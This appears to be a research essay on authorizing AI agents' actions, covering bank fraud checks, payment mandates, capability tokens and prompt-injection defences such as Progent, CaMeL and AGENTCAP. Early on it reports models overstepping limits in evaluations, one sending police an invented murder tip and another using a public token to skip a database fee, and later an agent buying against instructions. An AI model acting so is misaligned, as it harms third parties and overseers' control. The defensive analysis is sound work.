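Tests that have nothing to do with hacking can also affect people outside the test. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed some less serious cases, including some on US government websites. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the details. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out filling in forms. On July 18, the model came across a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip.

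The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic didn't discover what had happened until September 28, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic had scoped this test mostly by listing what was forbidden, which left the model free to do anything the list omitted. Listing only what was allowed would have prevented the tip, but it would also have blocked many harmless tasks that nobody had thought of, and the exercise was meant to have the model think of them.

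In another case, Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the required fee. The token gave the model access, but the agency had never agreed to free queries.

### Controlling where a test can go

Both organizations have since worked harder to contain their tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models that unexpectedly get internet access or try to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. Its newer tools blocked all of the October cases in testing, but Anthropic built them with those cases in mind, so this is weak evidence of how they will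 handle new ones. AISI is adding finer controls on which parts of the internet its agents can reach, and real-time monitoring of its tests.

These measures largely avoid the question of consent. If a test should stay inside the laboratory, a monitor can block any outside connection without knowing who asked for it or why. This works for a simulated network, but a penetration test of a client's live website has to go over the internet. The monitor then needs a list of the addresses the testers may attack, and the owners of the systems at those addresses have to confirm it.

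## How do banks handle payments whose authorization they cannot see?

Banks constantly decide whether to let a payment through without seeing whether the customer wanted it. In unauthorized fraud, a criminal makes a payment from a customer's card or account without the customer's approval. In an authorized push payment (APP) scam, the customer approves a bank transfer because a criminal has deceived them about who will get the money or what it is for.

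Correct credentials are only partial evidence that the customer approved a payment. A correct PIN makes it more likely that the customer is paying, but a thief may have learned the PIN. Credentials don't help detect an authorised push payment (APP) scam, because the customer enters them just as they would for a genuine payment.

The payroll email can go wrong in the same two ways. A thief who steals the agent's mailbox password can send the payroll file without anyone's approval. Or a criminal posing as the accounting firm can persuade the finance director to approve sending the file to a new address. That approval would be real, and a monitor that found it would let the email through.

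### Scoring payments and calling cardholders

*Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system modeled on one in daily use at a payment company. The payment terminal first checks the PIN, the balance, the spending limit and whether the card is blocked. The system then applies simple rules to refuse plainly fraudulent payments. Investigators write these rules to raise very few false alarms, and any payment that passes them goes through.

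The system then compares the payment with the cardholder's habits, such as their average spending and the location of recent purchases, and gives it a risk score. A handwritten rule might give a score of 0.95 to a purchase made less than an hour after one on another continent. A statistical model trained on past payments looks for patterns that investigators haven't thought of. Investigators call cardholders to ask whether the highest-scoring payments were genuine, and block the card if one wasn't.

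A bank's threshold for calling a cardholder depends on how many calls its staff can make. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. One of their datasets has about 180,000 payments a day, so very few cardholders ever get a call. Cardholders therefore have little reason to answer without thinking, unlike developers who face constant permission requests, and they usually know whether they made the payment.

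Banks do most of their checking after the money has moved. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues, 2022) reports that a check made during a payment must finish in about a tenth of a second. In the card system studied, the company blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days.

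One benefit of the delay is that later payments can help explain an earlier one. A first purchase abroad looks suspicious, but a series of purchases in the same area suggests that the cardholder is traveling. Nguyen and colleagues found that a model that also used the next two payments detected fraud better than one that used only past payments. Better detection helps a bank that can still block the card and prevent further losses.

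### Late and missing answers

Investigators settle only a few cases quickly by calling cardholders. Cardholders dispute other payments after reading their statements, sometimes weeks later. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the bank treats it as genuine. Some of these payments are frauds that nobody noticed, and the next model learns from them to treat similar payments as genuine.

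According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), late answers only make an error estimate out of date, provided that neither the delay nor the choice of cases depends on the model or the answer. The estimate becomes biased when the model's decisions determine which answers arrive. This happens with fraud models because investigators call mainly about the payments the model flags.

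Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied this bias in more than 75 million online card payments from 2013 to 2015, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. A model trained only on cards that investigators had checked was better at finding fraud among the riskiest payments than a model trained on older but complete data. But it was by far the worst at ranking all payments by risk, because its training data included few ordinary payments. A monitor trained only on the finance director's answers about suspicious emails could have the same weakness with emails that look routine.

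A standard correction for this bias gives more weight to the kinds of cases that are underrepresented in the training data, but here it made the model less accurate. The payments most likely to be fraudulent were also the most likely to be checked, so the correction gave the least weight to the clearest examples of fraud. The correction worked when the researchers chose payments at random from those over €500.

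The most successful approach trained separate models on the investigators' recent answers and on the older complete data, then averaged their scores. The researchers tested how it coped with abrupt shifts in spending and fraud patterns by joining payments from non-consecutive months. The share of checked cards that were fraudulent fell by 7.7% with the combined approach and by 12.5% with a model that used only the older data.

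Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proved that no model lets a bank guarantee the error rate of the payments it is approving today unless the bank assumes something about how fraud changes. The bank doesn't yet know which of today's payments are fraudulent, and its records up to today would look the same whether all of them were or none were.

Deng proposes investigating a random sample of payments, including ones the model would approve, and allowing for some change since the sample was taken. In simulations that used three datasets and assumed no such change, this justified automating 67% to 84% of decisions. Staff still had to review 24% to 46% of cases, counting the random checks. A bank that runs too few checks has to wait longer before it can automate anything, while too many use up the staff time that automation was supposed to save.

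### The cost of refusing good payments

Customers may switch to another card after a false decline, the refusal of a genuine payment. American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines* cites research by the payment company Fiserv, which found that the number of active cards falls by 20% among those with two or more false declines. Monthly spending falls by 15% on cards with at least two declines in six months. Visa's *A tale of two transactions* (2024) reports that customers are 2.5 times less likely to use a card again after more than three declines. *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026), by the consultancy Datos Insights, estimates that false declines cost the industry $213 billion worldwide in 2025.

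These companies sell services or advice to banks, so they benefit from making the problem look large. People whose cards are often declined may also differ from other customers in ways that affect their spending. Still, the figures give good reason to think that a false block can cost more than the delay of a single payment.

### Approving one amount to one payee

European payment law ties a customer's approval to a specific amount and payee. Under the dynamic linking rule in *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the bank must show the customer both details, and the customer's approval produces a code that is valid only for them. A criminal who intercepts a £500 payment to an accounting firm can't use the code to send £5,000 or to pay someone else. The European Banking Authority says the rule doesn't prescribe a particular technology.

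The EBA explains that when a customer approves many payments at once, as in a payroll run, the code has to be specific to the total and the payees. Someone could swap two employees' salaries without changing either. To prevent this, a company would need to tie the approval to each amount as well.

Under a similar rule, a monitor could check whether the payroll file and the recipient's address match the ones the finance director approved, which it couldn't do if the director had given only a general "yes".

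However, dynamic linking doesn't cover a payment's purpose. The victim of an APP scam sees the correct amount and payee and approves both, because the criminal has lied about why the money is needed.

### When the customer has been deceived

Before a transfer, British banks use a service called Confirmation of Payee to tell the customer whether the name they typed matches the name on the receiving account. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), the largest banking groups introduced it from 2020, and it covered around 90% of transactions on two major UK payment systems before later expansions. The service can reveal that an account supposedly held by an accounting firm belongs to someone else, but it can't detect a fraudulent investment company if the account really is in the company's name.

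Since October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have also had to refund eligible victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams up to £85,000 per claim. The bank that received the money pays half. Banks may deduct up to £100, and they can refuse customers who didn't take enough care, with exceptions for vulnerable people.

The UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that banks refunded £316 million under the policy in the 18 months to March 31, 2026, or 88% of the money lost in eligible cases. They closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected 3% because the customer hadn't taken enough care. Frontier Economics, which also counts some scams that the policy doesn't cover, puts the share of losses refunded at 65%, up from 54% before the policy.

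Banks differ widely in how they judge whether customers took enough care. One bank rejected more than a quarter of cases because it decided the customer had not, while others rejected none for this reason. Differences between the cases may explain some of the gap, but a customer's chance of a refund probably also depends on their bank.

It is harder to tell whether the policy has reduced scams. Frontier Economics found that monthly losses were about 21% lower in the policy's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. But the trade association UK Finance reported that losses rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, according to Phoebe Seers of Reuters. Frontier Economics counted scams by when they happened, whereas UK Finance counted them by when the bank closed the claim. Many claims closed in 2025 were about older scams, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

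To compare the two periods fairly, Frontier Economics included only losses reported within six months. These made up about 80% of the reported value in 2023, but the cutoff excludes many investment scams. One claims company's data suggests that victims take up to 18 months on average to report such scams, while the policy requires them to notify their bank within 13 months.

The PSR credits the policy with the whole £73 million fall. The policy applied to every firm at once, which left no comparison group, so Frontier Economics says only that it was a key driver. Losses fell most at the firms with the highest fraud rates before the policy. That may be because the policy gave them a stronger reason to act, but unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own.

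### Who pays for a mistake

A bank has more financial reason to question a payment when it is liable for some of the loss. Suppose a customer wants to transfer £1,000, there is a 2% chance that it is a scam, and a phone call costs the bank £5. If the customer would bear the whole loss, the bank has little direct financial reason to call. If the bank would have to refund half, its expected loss is £10, and calling saves the bank money on average if it stops more than half of such scams.

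Many customers will insist that the payment is genuine because they believe it is, so asking only whether they approved it is of little use. Bank staff told Frontier Economics that they try to get customers to reconsider the transaction, which they call "breaking the spell."

Banks that already refunded most victims told Frontier Economics that the policy mainly reinforced what they were doing. Others made bigger changes. At one firm, the prospect of paying refunds led the chief executive to review its controls, and the firm began holding riskier payments for checks. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. The policy also gave receiving banks a new reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect money. The sending bank may know little about these accounts.

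The same incentive can make banks too cautious, because they pay for missed scams while customers bear much of the inconvenience of needless delays. One firm told Frontier Economics that it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before." Another worried about stopping a business from paying its staff. Banks gave no comparable figures on delayed genuine payments, so the evaluation can't show whether they are now too strict. The ombudsman that handles customers' disputes with banks reported relatively few complaints about delays.

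Refunds could also make customers careless. The PSR has found no sign of this, but that is weak reassurance because just 24% of consumers surveyed knew about the policy.

### Purchases by AI agents

Permission can also be hidden when an AI agent shops for someone. The customer may have told the agent only to compare prices, but the shop sees just an order from the customer's account. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with mandates, digitally signed records of what the customer has approved. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, more than 60 companies supported AP2's launch, including American Express and Mastercard.

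In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. If the user is present, they see the final purchase and sign both mandates. This resembles dynamic linking, except that the user also approves the goods.

If the user won't be present, they sign "open" mandates that set limits, such as one shirt for less than $30. The signing screen runs on ordinary code, because a language model could misrepresent what they are signing. The open mandates also name the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them. When the agent finds a shirt for $28, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase and sends both sets to the companies involved.

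| Company | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Shop | The purchase matches the order the shop created and stays within the user's limits on what to buy |
| Payment credential provider and, where involved, card network | The payment stays within the user's limits on paying |
| Shop's payment processor | The payment credential is valid for this purchase |

Ordinary code does these checks, even at a company that uses AI for other parts of the sale. The card network can therefore verify the payment limits itself instead of relying on the agent's report of them.

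None of these companies can check whether the mandate reflects what the user meant. The agent drafts it from its own understanding of the request, and AP2 doesn't specify how. If the agent writes a limit of $50 for a user who wanted to spend about $30, and the user signs without reading it, the user has authorized $50.

Many purchases don't carry such limits. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using access to the shop that the user approved weeks earlier. The shop sees valid access and the payment service sees an ordinary charge, but only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy.

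A shop that followed AP2 would refuse this order unless the agent had a mandate to buy. For other arrangements, Luitel proposes that the agent's provider turn each request into limits, have the user approve them, and send them in a signed record to the shop and the payment service. A bill that US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents acting for users to keep records of their actions, but wouldn't expressly require companies to link their records in this way.

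Signed mandates can help settle a dispute by showing what the user approved and what each company saw. But as Luitel points out, AP2 doesn't specify who bears the loss. Banks in the UK changed their behavior because of who had to bear it.

### Where payments differ from other actions

Payments are easier to describe than most of what agents do. The amount and payee capture much of what matters about a transfer, so a bank can show them to the customer and tie the approval to them. No similarly short list works for everything a coding agent does. The details that matter when deleting a branch differ from those that matter when restarting a service, and someone has to work out what they are before a user can approve either action.

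Banks also hear about many mistakes because customers notice missing money and complain. But if the payroll agent sends the file to the wrong firm, the employees get no statement showing that their details have left the company. A monitor that treated every email without a complaint as authorized would therefore learn from many more false labels than a bank does.

A bank can also compensate a customer for a wrong decision. Sending banks in the UK recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims, but victims got most of their money back because the banks had to reimburse them. A company can compensate employees for a leak, but it can't make their salary and bank details secret again. A payroll monitor therefore can't let a doubtful action through and check it later, as card companies do with payments.

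## Can permission be written so that a monitor can verify it?

A payroll monitor has to determine whether an email is authorized before it goes out. Signed payment mandates allow this kind of check for purchases. Computer scientists have worked on the general problem for decades. Their standard example is a program that destroyed a company's billing records without breaking any rule.

### The confused deputy

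*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. Customers could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing data because the compiler had permission to write there.

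The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the staff gave the compiler its extra right. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because its authority came from two sources, the customer and the company, and it had no way to indicate which one it was using. Blocking the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and blocking the whole directory would have stopped people who were entitled to write there. The staff added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

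The payroll agent can become a confused deputy when it reads a forged invoice, because it uses the company's email access to write to an address the attacker supplied. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection in general as a confused deputy problem, in which untrusted text borrows the user's authority.

Common software for building agents does little to prevent this by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three limit which tools an agent can call, but none checks by default whether the values in a particular call, such as the account that will receive a payment, are authorized. In a demonstration with a simulated shop, LangChain carried out a call that redirected the shop's payouts to an attacker's account. The call was well formed, and the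 agent was allowed to use the tool.

### Access lists and capabilities

The reference monitor described earlier consults a grid of who may do what. One design stores the grid as an access list attached to each file, naming the users and programs that may use it. Another gives each program a set of capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify an object and carry the right to use it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that the two designs are fundamentally different, although they can look like the same grid stored in different ways.

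Hardy's compiler shows why the difference between access lists and capabilities matters. With access lists, the customer supplies only the output file's name, and the system checks whether the compiler, not the customer, may write to that file. With capabilities, the customer must supply a token for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing file has no token for it, and the compiler uses its own token only for the statistics.

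Capabilities help with AI agents only if they are narrow enough. Separate tokens for reading the payroll folder and sending email would still let the payroll agent send the unapproved email, so the company would need to issue a token for sending a specific file to a specific recipient.

### Permission that can only shrink

An agent that holds such a token may need to pass part of its authority to a sub-agent. The monitor must then be sure that the sub-agent received no more authority than the agent had. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced one solution, a token called a macaroon that any holder can restrict further but nobody can loosen.

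Macaroons use HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Computing the code without the key isn't feasible, and the code doesn't reveal the key. In an example from Birgisson and colleagues, a storage service holds numbered chunks of data and a secret key K.

1. The service picks a random identifier N and computes the code s₀ = HMAC(K, N). Whoever holds N and s₀ has access to everything.
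2. The holder wants to share only chunks 100 to 500. They compute s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "chunk 100 to 500") and pass on N, the restriction and s₁, but keep s₀ to themselves.
3. The recipient wants to let someone else read those chunks but not change them. They compute s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "read only") and pass on N, both restrictions and s₂.
4. When a request arrives, the service starts from K and recomputes the whole chain. If the result matches s₂, it checks that the request satisfies both restrictions.

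The last person can't remove "read only," because that would require s₁, which they never received and can't compute from s₂. Adding a more generous restriction doesn't help either, since the request must satisfy every restriction in the list.

A restriction can also require fresh proof from another service. A macaroon for the payroll email could require the ticketing system to confirm that the director's approval is still open. The agent would have to obtain that confirmation and present it with the request.

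Birgisson and colleagues place macaroons in a broader family that includes proof-carrying authorization, in which the requester supplies signed statements and a proof that the statements together imply permission. For example, one statement might establish that the finance director controls payroll data, and another might establish that the director approved this email. The monitor only has to check the proof, which is easier than searching the company's systems for the evidence.

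Macaroons have two drawbacks for this purpose. Anyone who steals one can use it, unless a restriction ties it to a particular user or device. Verifying one also requires the issuing service's secret key, so a separate monitor would have to ask the service or hold a copy of the key. Public-key signatures avoid the second problem, since anyone can check them without being able to create them, but they take more computation.

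Most companies already use OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar. OAuth permissions are often short labels such as "read mail." An extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets software request more specific permissions, such as permission to pay a stated amount to a stated payee. Another extension, token exchange, lets an agent exchange its token for one with narrower permissions to give to a sub-agent.

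Each exchange requires a request to a central server. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) compares this with a system in which agents restrict macaroons themselves. Macaroons made delegation about 30 times faster and roughly halved the number of network calls. However, a central server that handles every exchange can refuse one as soon as someone revokes the original permission. In CAPMAS, the server doesn't see the intermediate steps as they happen and checks the finished token when an agent tries to use it.

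Exchanging one token for another can also obscure who delegated what. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, argues that the new token does not record the original chain of authorization. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that name both the user who delegated authority and the agent that received it. An agent that logs in as the user leaves no record of this delegation.

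### The payroll approval as a record

Suppose the finance director approves the payroll email by signing the following record with a private key that only the director can use.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Grantor | The finance director |
| Agent | The payroll agent, identified by its own public key |
| Action | Send one email with one attachment |
| File | March payroll, identified by a digital fingerprint of its contents |
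| Recipient | The exact address of the accounting firm's audit team |
| Purpose | Annual audit |
| Expiry | Friday at 6 p.m. |
| Further delegation | To one sub-agent, which may not delegate further |

The agent attaches this record when it asks to send the email. The monitor first checks the signature with the director's public key, which shows that nobody has altered the record. It then confirms that the director is entitled to release payroll data, which the record can't establish by itself. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes that organizations keep an up-to-date register of who may decide what, which the monitor would consult each time someone relies on a grant.

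Next, the monitor checks that the request comes from the named agent, and compares the action, file and recipient in the grant with the outgoing email. It has to inspect the email itself because the agent's description could be wrong. Finally, it checks that the grant hasn't expired, been revoked or already been used.

| What happens | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the March file to the approved address | Allowed | Everything matches |
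| The recipient's address has one letter changed | Blocked | The recipient doesn't match |
| An attacker edits the record to match the changed address | Blocked | The signature is no longer valid |
| The director revokes the grant on Wednesday and the agent tries to send the file on Thursday | Blocked | The grant is on the revocation list |
| The agent tells a sub-agent to send the file but passes on no grant | Blocked | The record names a different agent |
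| The agent passes on a grant limited to the next hour | Allowed within the hour | The director permitted one delegation |
| The accounting firm wants the file for a sales pitch | Allowed | The purpose isn't visible in the email |

Revocation works only if the monitor checks the grant's status just before the email goes out, because the director's signature remains mathematically valid after the director changes their mind. If the list of revoked grants is unavailable, the monitor has to block a possibly valid email or risk allowing one whose grant was revoked. A short expiry limits that risk but means the director has to renew the grant more often. Some organizations, such as hospitals, also need a way to proceed without a grant in an emergency.

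Signed grants also deal with the earlier problem of a main agent's order looking like a user's permission. The monitor blocks the email unless the sub-agent has received a grant, however clear the order is.

When there is a grant to pass on, the monitor has to check the chain of delegation. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe an authorization system for agents that defines a valid handoff with five conditions. If the original grant covers action a on resource r, with b uses, expiry e and d further delegations, the delegated grant has to satisfy:

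a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d

The last condition guarantees that the chain ends. The monitor checks every link from the sub-agent back to the original grant, including whether anyone has revoked a grant in the chain.

If every handoff follows such rules, nobody further down the chain can gain authority. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves this by induction, since each step can only remove permissions or add obligations. But the proof assumes that the token carries the detailed limits and that the monitor can evaluate them. A token that contains only the label "send mail" doesn't meet the first condition.

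Limits on how many times a grant can be used need a further safeguard. Suppose the director's grant allows one email, and the agent passes it to two sub-agents. Each sub-agent's grant is as narrow as the original, but together they could send two emails. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that narrowing alone doesn't prevent this. The simplest solution is to keep the count of uses in one place and have the monitor reserve a use before it allows an email.

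Identifying the file by its exact fingerprint can cause false blocks. If the payroll department corrects one salary after the director signs, the fingerprint changes and the monitor rejects the corrected file. The company could instead approve "the current March payroll file," but then the monitor has to rely on whoever decides which file is current. The record also doesn't cover the text of the email, so the agent could paste April's salaries there. To prevent that, the director would have to approve the text too, or the company would have to use a fixed message.

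Purpose is the hardest field to check. AGENTCAP requires the agent to declare a purpose for each request and checks it against an approved list. Suresh and Gao don't treat the declaration as evidence of what the agent is doing, because the model supplies it. But it does prevent the agent from reusing a token for a different declared purpose.

### Who signs for the agent?

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to add records of permission to existing login systems. Their design uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, and the second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and can set out what the agent may do. It should also include an expiry time or a place to check whether it has been revoked. An outside service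 can then verify which agent is making a request, who it is acting for and what that person allowed.

South and colleagues recommend writing limits on resources, such as files and websites, in a structured language that ordinary software can enforce. They consider plain-language instructions useful for describing tasks but too ambiguous to rely on alone. In their example, a user writes that the agent may work in the "projectAlpha" folders but not in the financial ones. A language model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders, which the user corrects and approves. South and colleagues leave the reliability of these translations to future work.

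### Rules that adapt to the task

Progent, a system described by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), has a language model write the rules for each task. The rules specify which tools the agent may call and with which values. Ordinary code checks every call against the rules and blocks anything they don't mention.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy lets the agent search only for that email. The agent then finds that Alice has asked for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's account on the messaging service Slack, so the model proposes a policy that also allows reading emails and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing posts only to that name.

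Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, to compare each proposed policy with the current one. If the new policy allows no call that the old one blocked, Progent adopts it automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. Suppose one of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If that instruction leads the model to propose a rule allowing this, the solver detects the new permission, and the approver can refuse it.

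Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking and email in which attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. Without protection, 39.9% of these attacks succeeded, but with Progent only 1.0% did. On another benchmark, ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo would have required approval.

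The approval step contributed nothing to the 1.0% result, because the researchers set Progent to accept every expansion, as a careless user might. When the initial policy stayed unchanged throughout the task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. So most of the protection came from a language model writing a sensible policy before the agent had read anything an attacker could influence. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

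### Tracking where a value came from

A policy that allows an agent to send email may still let an attacker choose the address. CaMeL, a design from 2025, addresses this by tracking the origin of each piece of data. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one language model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model extracts values from untrusted material, such as emails, but can't give instructions to the first. The software that runs the program labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those labels against a policy.

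If a forged invoice supplied the address for the payroll email, the label would show that the address came from an invoice. A policy that accepts addresses only from the user or the company's contact list would block the email. A sandbox that can only allow or forbid email offers less protection, because *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an injected instruction can still leak data through any email connection the sandbox permits. But the policy would also block an email to an address that the director had genuinely sent in a message, unless the software could verify the message.

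CaMeL's checks can prevent an agent from finishing its work. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 37.5% of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with its policies on, about half as many as with them off. The paper's own system, which also tracks data flow, completed about twice as many as CaMeL did with its policies on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The loss therefore seems to come from CaMeL's particular design and policies rather than from tracking data in general, although the comparison covered few tasks and was made by the rival system's designers.

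AGENTCAP combines labels for the source of important values with short-lived tokens for each call. Suresh and Gao ran it on all four areas of AgentDojo and compared it with Progent.

| Agent's model | Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 45.6% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | Progent | About 5% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o | AGENTCAP | 5.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 33.2% | 75.7% |
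| GPT-5.4 | AGENTCAP | 0% | 75.0% |

Without an attack, AGENTCAP reduced task completion by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 points with GPT-5.4. It blocked some legitimate calls because the agent had skipped a required step or used a value that nothing in the trusted material supported.

Progent did worse in Suresh and Gao's tests than in its own paper, which reported little loss of task completion. They restored two attack tasks that Progent's released version leaves out, which may explain some of the difference in attack success. They attribute the blocked work to Progent's generated policies, which often allowed only the values the model had predicted.

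The two systems also got their policies in different ways. Suresh and Gao wrote AGENTCAP's policies themselves, using descriptions of the tools and the users' tasks, and fixed them before the tests, while Progent's model had to work out most of its policy from each request. AGENTCAP's results are therefore a fair guide for routine jobs like payroll, where a company could write policies in advance, but a poorer one for a general assistant whose tasks are unpredictable.

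These benchmarks measure protection against attackers and provide little evidence about overreach. A model that wrote a policy from one of AmPermBench's vague requests would probably leave out the same limits the user did. Progent lets an organization add permanent rules that override the task's policy, so a rule against deleting other people's files would help if someone thought to add it beforehand.

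### When the monitor can wait

A monitor doesn't always have to refuse an action immediately when a grant is missing. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) sets out requirements for a monitor that can allow, deny or modify an action, ask a person to approve it, or defer the decision by suspending the action until more information arrives. In Errico's example, an agent starts replacing passwords or access keys outside the usual maintenance period. This may be legitimate, but the monitor can't tell from the user's request or the agent's earlier actions.

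Deferring a decision is useful when permission is recorded somewhere the monitor hasn't yet looked. The monitor could hold the payroll email while it searches the ticketing system, and ask the director only if it finds nothing. Waiting alone won't help if nobody has decided whether to give permission, for example whether the new subcontractor may receive the file. The monitor also needs a deadline for its decision, because an audit may depend on the email.

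AARM also compares each action with the user's original request and what the agent has done since. If a user asks for a sales summary for company leaders, and the agent reads customer records and then tries to email an outside address, the monitor can block the email even though a list of permissions would normally allow both actions. But the monitor then has to interpret whether an action fits the request, and a signed grant is meant to avoid that uncertainty.

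### Standards are still at an early stage

Outside companies have to agree on a grant's format before they can check it. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NIST asked organizations how they use, identify and authorize agents, and which standards they follow. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the paper received more than 600 formal responses, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate workable approaches. NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. This work may lead to practical guidance, but it hasn't yet produced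 a standard format for grants.

Transaction Tokens for Agents is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. Its tokens would carry information about the user and the agents involved through a chain of requests. As of October 2026 it was an individual draft, meaning that no IETF working group had adopted it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* notes that the draft doesn't track how much of an allowance agents have used, so it wouldn't stop two sub-agents from each sending the payroll file under a grant for one email.

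The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, uses OAuth to control access to the servers that provide those tools. Suresh and Gao point out that the protocol doesn't standardize checks on the purpose of each call or the source of its values. A company that wants the payroll checks described above therefore has to build them itself or buy a product that may not work with its accountants' systems.

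### Turning a request into a policy

All these systems need someone to turn a request into precise rules, and a mistake at that point can undo the benefits of exact checking. Some attacks that got past AGENTCAP used values its policy didn't protect or arrived through data its policy hadn't labeled as untrusted. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the same objection to Progent, whose guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. Handwritten rules can also block legitimate work. When Suresh and Gao ran an automatic check on their own customer-service policy, they found that two conflicting rules prevented any agent from getting permission to delete a customer.

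Researchers disagree about whether a language model should write the rules. Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of a policy should ever come from a model, because an attack that corrupts an agent's action could also corrupt its permissions. ScopeGate, a monitor built on this principle, uses fixed lists of approved values. In a 40-round test, it blocked all 29 unauthorized calls that an AI attacker proposed. Shi and colleagues accept rules written by a model if it writes the first set before reading untrusted material and later expansions need approval.

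Their approach largely answers the worry about attackers, but the model can still misunderstand an honest request. Tests of CAPMAS, which matches a user's request to a short list of relevant permissions, give some idea of how often this happens. It found the complete set for about 90% of requests, so about one in ten would lack a permission it needed. It also removed 99.5% of the unnecessary permissions that agents would have had by inheriting all of the user's, which greatly reduces what a confused agent could do.

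Mellafe Zuvic's rule seems practical for payroll data, because a company sends the file to few recipients and can list them by hand. A general assistant needs something closer to Progent, ideally with the user reviewing the rules, although people may read them no more carefully than other permission requests.

### Broad grants and careless signatures

Narrow grants take effort to write and renew, so people may write broad ones instead, as many Claude Code users did with their rules to avoid prompts. A finance director who tires of approving each email could sign a grant to "send the accountants any file until December." The monitor would verify the signature correctly and let nearly everything through.

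A written grant at least shows how broad the permission is. The company can search for grants that cover whole folders or last for months, which it can't do with spoken permissions. It can also forbid such grants for payroll data, even if the director signs them. For less sensitive files, the director may want a broad grant, and a monitor that required approval for each file would cause delays for little benefit.

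A signature also doesn't show that the director understood the grant. Errico cites research in which attackers manipulated approval screens so that people saw one action while the software carried out another. The company can prevent this by having ordinary code build the screen from the same fields that the monitor will check. If the screen shows the file, the full address and the expiry, the director has a chance to notice a mistake.

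That doesn't stop a criminal from tricking a director into signing a grant for a new address. For any address that has never received payroll data, the company could require a second person to call the firm on a number the company already has, and then sign the grant too.

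## What should the agent know about its own permissions, and when should it ask?

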